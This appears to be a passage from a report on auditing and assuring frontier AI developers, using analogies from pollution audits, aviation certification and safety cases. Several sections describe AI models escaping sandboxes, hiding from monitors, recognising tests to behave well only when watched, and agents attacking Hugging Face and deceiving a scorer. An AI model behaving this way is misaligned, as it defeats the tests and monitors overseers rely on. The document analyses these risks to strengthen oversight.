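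Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Both studies fit the theory that a client's money can influence an expert's judgement, but neither was an experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies might explain part of the results.

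In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency then had less to lose by giving an unwelcome rating, but the companies that wanted the ratings still paid for them.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire auditors who measure their pollution during three visits a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a firm's certification for false reports.

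These safeguards did not work well. Among plants that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, they ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

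- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

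Toward the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

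The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the average reduction depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these high readings are genuine. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which may be why the dirtiest plants responded most. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities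 such as electricity at about 10% of the plants.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported much higher pollution as soon as accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that this incentive mattered, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They expect the parts to work poorly alone. For instance, a flat fee without backchecks would leave an auditor free to take a bribe.

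Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI developers are very different from textile plants, but the conflict of interest is the same. The experiment also gives reason to doubt the usual safeguards, since limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing certification had not stopped widespread false reporting in Gujarat.

### How AI differs from accounting

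A backcheck is useful only if two competent people should get nearly the same result. A second team could repeat N-4's hacking tests on the same version and compare the scores. An assessor's judgement that the overall risk was low would be much harder to check, because two honest experts might disagree. Accountants have several advantages here.

The criteria for financial audits are largely settled. Northfield's financial auditor applies rules that also apply to Northfield's rivals, but its safety auditor may have to use a framework that Northfield wrote. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders have verified few safety claims, partly because developers have rarely made claims specific enough to verify.

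Financial audits also examine a more stable subject than AI safety audits do. Northfield's revenue for last year does not change when the company updates its software, but N-4's behaviour may. Accounts contain some uncertain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, but an auditor can compare last year's estimate with what customers later paid. Severe AI accidents are too rare to test predictions about them this way.

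Accountants can measure most of what they examine in a single unit, money. If an auditor finds errors of $2 million and $4 million that both inflate profit, the total of $6 million exceeds a $5 million threshold. Reviewers of AI developers have no common unit for adding a skipped biology test to a weak filter. Developers keep huge numbers of records, so a reviewer can count missing test results or unmonitored hours, but these counts don't directly measure danger. One harmful answer in 10,000 might be a nuisance in a chatbot but a disaster in a model that can help design a virus.

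Investors can sue auditors over false accounts, and the PCAOB can fine them. An AI assessor may have obligations under its contract with the developer, but what it owes a hospital that relied on its report is much less clear. More liability would encourage careful work but could make assessors avoid difficult conclusions, as auditors of online platforms may have done during official investigations.

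Finally, accountants belong to a large profession with exams, licences and common training. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees working on them. Conventional information security is an exception because firms already have established methods for testing it, but these cover only some of the threats to an AI developer.

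Compliance reviews resemble financial audits more closely than adequacy reviews do. An examiner can sample records to check whether Northfield kept a precise promise, and a second examiner can repeat the work. But neither examiner has an equivalent of accounting principles for deciding whether the promise was good enough.

### Paying AI assessors from a common fund

Reformers could start by changing who pays, since that would not require settled criteria. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, which Koivula and Tlaie say is similar to the average audit fees of large American companies.

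The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. Assessors would have to meet standards for experience and security, and would move to a different developer after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference.

Even the smallest of these contributions, $10 million, would pay for 25 times as much computing as METR's investigators used to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provided that computing, worth about $400,000, for free.

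Under this formula, a developer that rents its computing power could contribute much less than a rival that builds data centres, because it may have little capital spending of its own. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis. A voluntary fund would also depend on its contributors' goodwill. If several developers disliked a strict assessor, they could threaten to leave the fund, which might then choose more lenient assessors for everybody.

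Brundage and colleagues discuss other possible payers but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The table lists the main options and the conflicts of interest that would remain under each.

| Who pays | Why it might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It is simple and already common | The assessor may soften findings to keep the client |
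| A common industry fund | No single developer hires or dismisses the assessor | Developers may jointly prefer lenient assessors |
| A pool run by a regulator | Developers cannot withdraw the money | A government may want favourable results or cut the budget |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their losses stop at the limit of the policy |
| Business customers in high-risk fields | They want to know whether the product is safe | They may ignore harm to other people |

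Insurers may have the strongest financial reason to want accurate findings about ordinary accidents, but their interest is weaker for catastrophes. An insurer that covers Northfield for up to $1 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie also see the global scale of AI risks as an obstacle to insurance, and want liability laws that make clear who must pay for harm.

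None of these payment models would give assessors access to a developer's systems. Even METR, which refuses fees from AI companies, has to ask them for access. In Gujarat, plants had a legal duty to submit an audit, and the regulator could close those that did not. A fund for AI assessors would be much stronger alongside a similar duty, because a developer could not respond to a strict assessor by refusing access to all assessors.

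The proposed fund also lacks some important parts of the Gujarat system. Koivula and Tlaie want a second person to check assessors' work, but they do not propose having an independent team repeat a random share of it or tying assessors' pay to accuracy. A fund could set aside money for repeat tests and withhold future work from assessors whose results the tests did not confirm. Without such checks, an assessor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please could still be careless.

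## Engineering assurance: safety cases, inspection and certification

Engineers who check boilers, aircraft and oil platforms follow rules, as financial auditors do, but they mainly judge whether the equipment is safe enough to use. Engineering assurance is therefore closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review, except that a regulator can often keep unsafe equipment out of service.

### Boiler inspection

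After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, boiler owners in the region founded an association to inspect its members' boilers. Similar associations spread across Germany, and the authorities came to accept their inspections in place of official ones. They grew into the Technische Überwachungsvereine (technical inspection associations), or TÜV, which now inspect cars, lifts and factories.

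A boiler inspector looks for cracks, measures the thickness of the walls, tests the safety valve, and may fill the boiler with water at more than its normal pressure. Suppose a wall must be at least 10 mm thick, now measures 12 mm, and loses 0.5 mm a year to corrosion. It should stay thick enough for four years, so the inspector might come back in two. Scheduling inspections this way works because boilers wear out slowly and in ways that engineers understand. An AI model doesn't wear out, but its developer can change it overnight, so inspecting it after each important change would be more useful than inspecting it on fixed dates.

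The boiler owners chose and paid their own inspectors, as most AI developers do. But the owners could lose a factory if an inspector missed a crack, and explosions were common enough to show whether inspection was working. An AI developer might bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Even a respected inspection body can fail when the company being inspected chooses and pays it. In 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, working for the mining company that owned a dam at Brumadinho, declared the dam stable. It collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

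### Type certification in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer needs a *type certificate*, a regulator's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then performs calculations, laboratory tests and flight tests, and the regulator or people acting for it check the results. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. A significant change to the design needs new approval.

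The equivalent for AI would be a certificate for N-4 itself, whereas an ISO certificate covers how Northfield manages its work. A digital fingerprint can easily confirm that a copy of N-4 matches the approved version. Approving the design would be much harder. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear before they build it, but nobody can calculate from N-4's weights how it will respond to an unusual request.

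Aviation rules also define an acceptable level of risk. For large airliners, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause such an outcome, however unlikely the failure. AI developers and governments have not agreed on any comparable figure.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

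On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

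Cullen recommended that each operator prepare a safety case for its installation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British industry already used them, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* traces the first compulsory ones in the UK to 1984 rules on major industrial hazards.

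Under regulations that Britain adopted in 1992, an offshore operator has to write a safety case that identifies what could cause a major accident and shows that the risks have been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. This means that any further reduction would take far more money, time or trouble than it was worth. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the safety case, and remains responsible for safety afterwards.

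This regime makes the operator analyse the dangers of its own platform, which it knows better than any inspector does. A fixed list of rules might omit a danger specific to one installation, and an operator who followed the list might not look for others. But the company writes the argument for its own safety, so the regime's effectiveness depends heavily on who reviews that argument and whether they can reject it.

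### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case has four main parts. The *claim* is what the developer wants to show, and the *context* is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold. The *evidence* consists of test results, records and analysis. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose Northfield wants its engineers to use N-5, its newest model, as a coding agent.

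| Part | Northfield's safety case for N-5 |
|---|---|
| Context | One fixed version of N-5 writes code for Northfield's own engineers until June, in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) without internet access |
| Claim | The chance that N-5 attacks a computer outside Northfield during this period is below 1 in 1,000 |
| Argument | To attack an outside computer, N-5 would have to escape its sandbox, and the monitors would have to miss the escape or alert staff too late |
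| Evidence | Results of attempts to break out of the sandbox, staged escapes that test the monitors, and records of how quickly staff answered alerts |

A compliance reviewer would check that Northfield had carried out the break-out attempts it promised. Someone reviewing the safety case would also ask whether the attempts were skilful enough, and whether N-5 could do the same damage in another way, such as by hiding malicious code in software that Northfield sends to customers. If N-5 could, the argument fails even though all the evidence is accurate.

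Claims within a safety case can depend on one another. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will assess four claims, as quoted by Mowshowitz. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts would be weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without detectable signs.

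The context is particularly hard to define for AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, some of the risks they are responsible for go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. Northfield might include N-5, its sandbox and its monitors but forget a shared server through which hundreds of copies could exchange messages. This omission is realistic, since OpenAI's agents communicated on an improvised message board before they attacked Hugging Face.

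Engineers also usually limit a safety case to particular operating conditions and intended use, as Long points out. An offshore operator can describe the pressures its pipes must withstand, but Northfield can't list everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. Its case would also have to cover deliberate misuse and a model that works against its developer. Northfield could simplify the problem by restricting what N-5 may do, as in the table, but a case limited to internal coding would not support a public release.

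### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI took up the idea on September 28, 2026, days after pausing the training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

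Bu (卜) describes the main requirements in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documents should explain how the company discourages bad behaviour during training and how it contains and monitors its models. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. The company should also have a plan to pause every related run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

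Before approval, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. According to Bu, neither the committee nor the auditors can veto the run.

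The dissent is valuable because it gives somebody the job of finding faults, and three separate vetoes are better than one. But all three veto holders work for the company that wants to train the model, so this is a first-party check. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. He wants the company to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise, Northfield could block fifty escape attempts by N-5 and report a year without incidents.

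The senior managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but also to play down incidents, unless the company rewards them for finding problems. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that developers should be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for. For example, if N-5 had graded a later model's answers during training, Northfield might need to undo the effects on that model too.

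By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the reviews are.

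Unlike offshore operators, AI developers in Britain do not need a regulator to accept their safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. AISI wants to help the industry develop good practice, which might later become formal standards.

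Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes using safety cases to decide when AI development should slow down, even if outside auditors must be convinced. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies might then carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval. He also objects that a company could have a good case for each release while thieves stole its methods, and that waiting until a model looks dangerous may leave too little time to stop.

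OpenAI's proposal partly answers the objection about timing, since it applies during training as well as at release. The objection about evidence is harder to answer. A strict reviewer could reject any case with weak evidence, but would have to be free to do so repeatedly. OpenAI's three approvers are under the commercial pressure that worries Westover.

### How many tests are enough

Tests can support a claim about a low failure rate, but they require many trials. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials that a model with a rate of $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

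$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Northfield might prefer to retrain the model to fix the failure, but the retrained model is a new version, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

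The rule also shows that a small test can easily miss a real problem. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, a tester needs about 200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and has a 47% chance of seeing none in 50 runs.

A low failure rate may still be too high for a widely used product. If customers give N-4 a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a thousand failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy answers, but not if they are attacks on other companies.

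Aircraft makers cannot show by testing alone that a failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. They instead combine tests of individual parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together. If an aircraft can fly safely with either of two independent systems, and each system fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

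OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring. Suppose N-5 escapes its sandbox in 1 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous acts. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 of 100,000 runs. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, the figure rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2,000. Aircraft engineers also worry about shared causes of failure, but they don't have to consider whether a broken sensor will deliberately deceive its backup.

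### When a model can recognise a test

The 3/p rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one request are not 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Tests in English may reveal little about how a model handles requests in Gujarati, and ten-minute tests may reveal little about an agent that works for a week.

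A model that detects tests causes a more serious problem. Suppose N-5 misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, and it detects 99% of Northfield's tests. Only about 30 of 3,000 tests would show how it behaves in real use. N-5 would have about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. If it passed, Northfield would claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when the rate in real use was 1 in 100. Running ten times as many tests would probably expose a failure in this example, but would not help if N-5 detected every test.

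Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is a practical concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive a scorer that they believed was checking their records. This shows that models can adapt their behaviour to how they expect to be judged, though it doesn't prove that the agents would have behaved well if they had expected a stricter scorer. METR also had doubts about Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6, partly because the model might have recognised tests.

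OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Developers can look for this in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. They can also build tests from real tasks or study a model's internal workings. Each method may catch some cases that the others miss, though none supports a precise failure rate the way 3,000 independent trials of a pump would. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release.

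Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. He believes that they operate with "far less redundancy and rigor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. His comparison is a fair criticism of company practice, but borrowing methods from those industries will not by itself solve the problem of AI models recognizing when they are being tested, which does not arise with reactors.

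### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explains in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He called the loss "an accident waiting to happen".

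The Nimrod already had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He believed that a careful one would have revealed the risk of fire and prevented the crash.

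Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry as finding that many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that led to the fire. QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it.

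Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but the RAF had modified the aircraft in that time, including for in-flight refuelling. A long record supports a claim only about the aircraft and missions that produced it. AI developers could easily make the same mistake of relying on an earlier version's record. The weeks of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 were reasonable evidence about that model, but they would be a poor reason to read the next model's safety case less carefully.

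A developer that writes its own safety case needs a reviewer who expects to find something wrong. OpenAI's dissent partly meets this need if the dissenter has enough time and doesn't depend on the training team for promotion. QinetiQ was called independent and still failed, so the reviewer must examine the underlying evidence, and the company must not be able to finish the case while serious hazards remain unresolved. It also helps if a real decision depends on the outcome, whereas the Nimrod kept flying throughout the years in which its safety case was being written.

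Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors to look for danger instead of collecting support for a conclusion. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). In April 2010, the government created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) to regulate the safety of military flying.

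### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The FAA had certified the design in 2017. Like other regulators, it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything. Boeing therefore paid many of the people who decided whether its work met the FAA's rules.

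During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change, according to the US transport department's inspector general. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. A committee of the House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result and did not report it to the agency.

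Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a modest update. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Flying had become extremely safe under delegation, so employees may still be able to check some of their company's work, but the crashes show that it is dangerous to have them judge a new, safety-critical feature when their employer needs a quick approval. The three OpenAI managers who can veto a training run are in a similar position, and so, to a lesser extent, is an outside auditor whom a developer can replace. Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees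 who act for it and by forbidding manufacturers to interfere with their work. AI developers could similarly let the board or an outside body appoint the people who hold a veto and decide whether to dismiss them.

The MAX's certification as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967 is also a warning to AI developers. Northfield might describe N-5 as N-4 with a few improvements, much as Boeing presented the MAX as another 737, in order to use the exception for similar models in the EU's Code of Practice. Someone outside Northfield should decide whether that description is accurate, because a small design change may create a danger that the earlier assessment did not cover.
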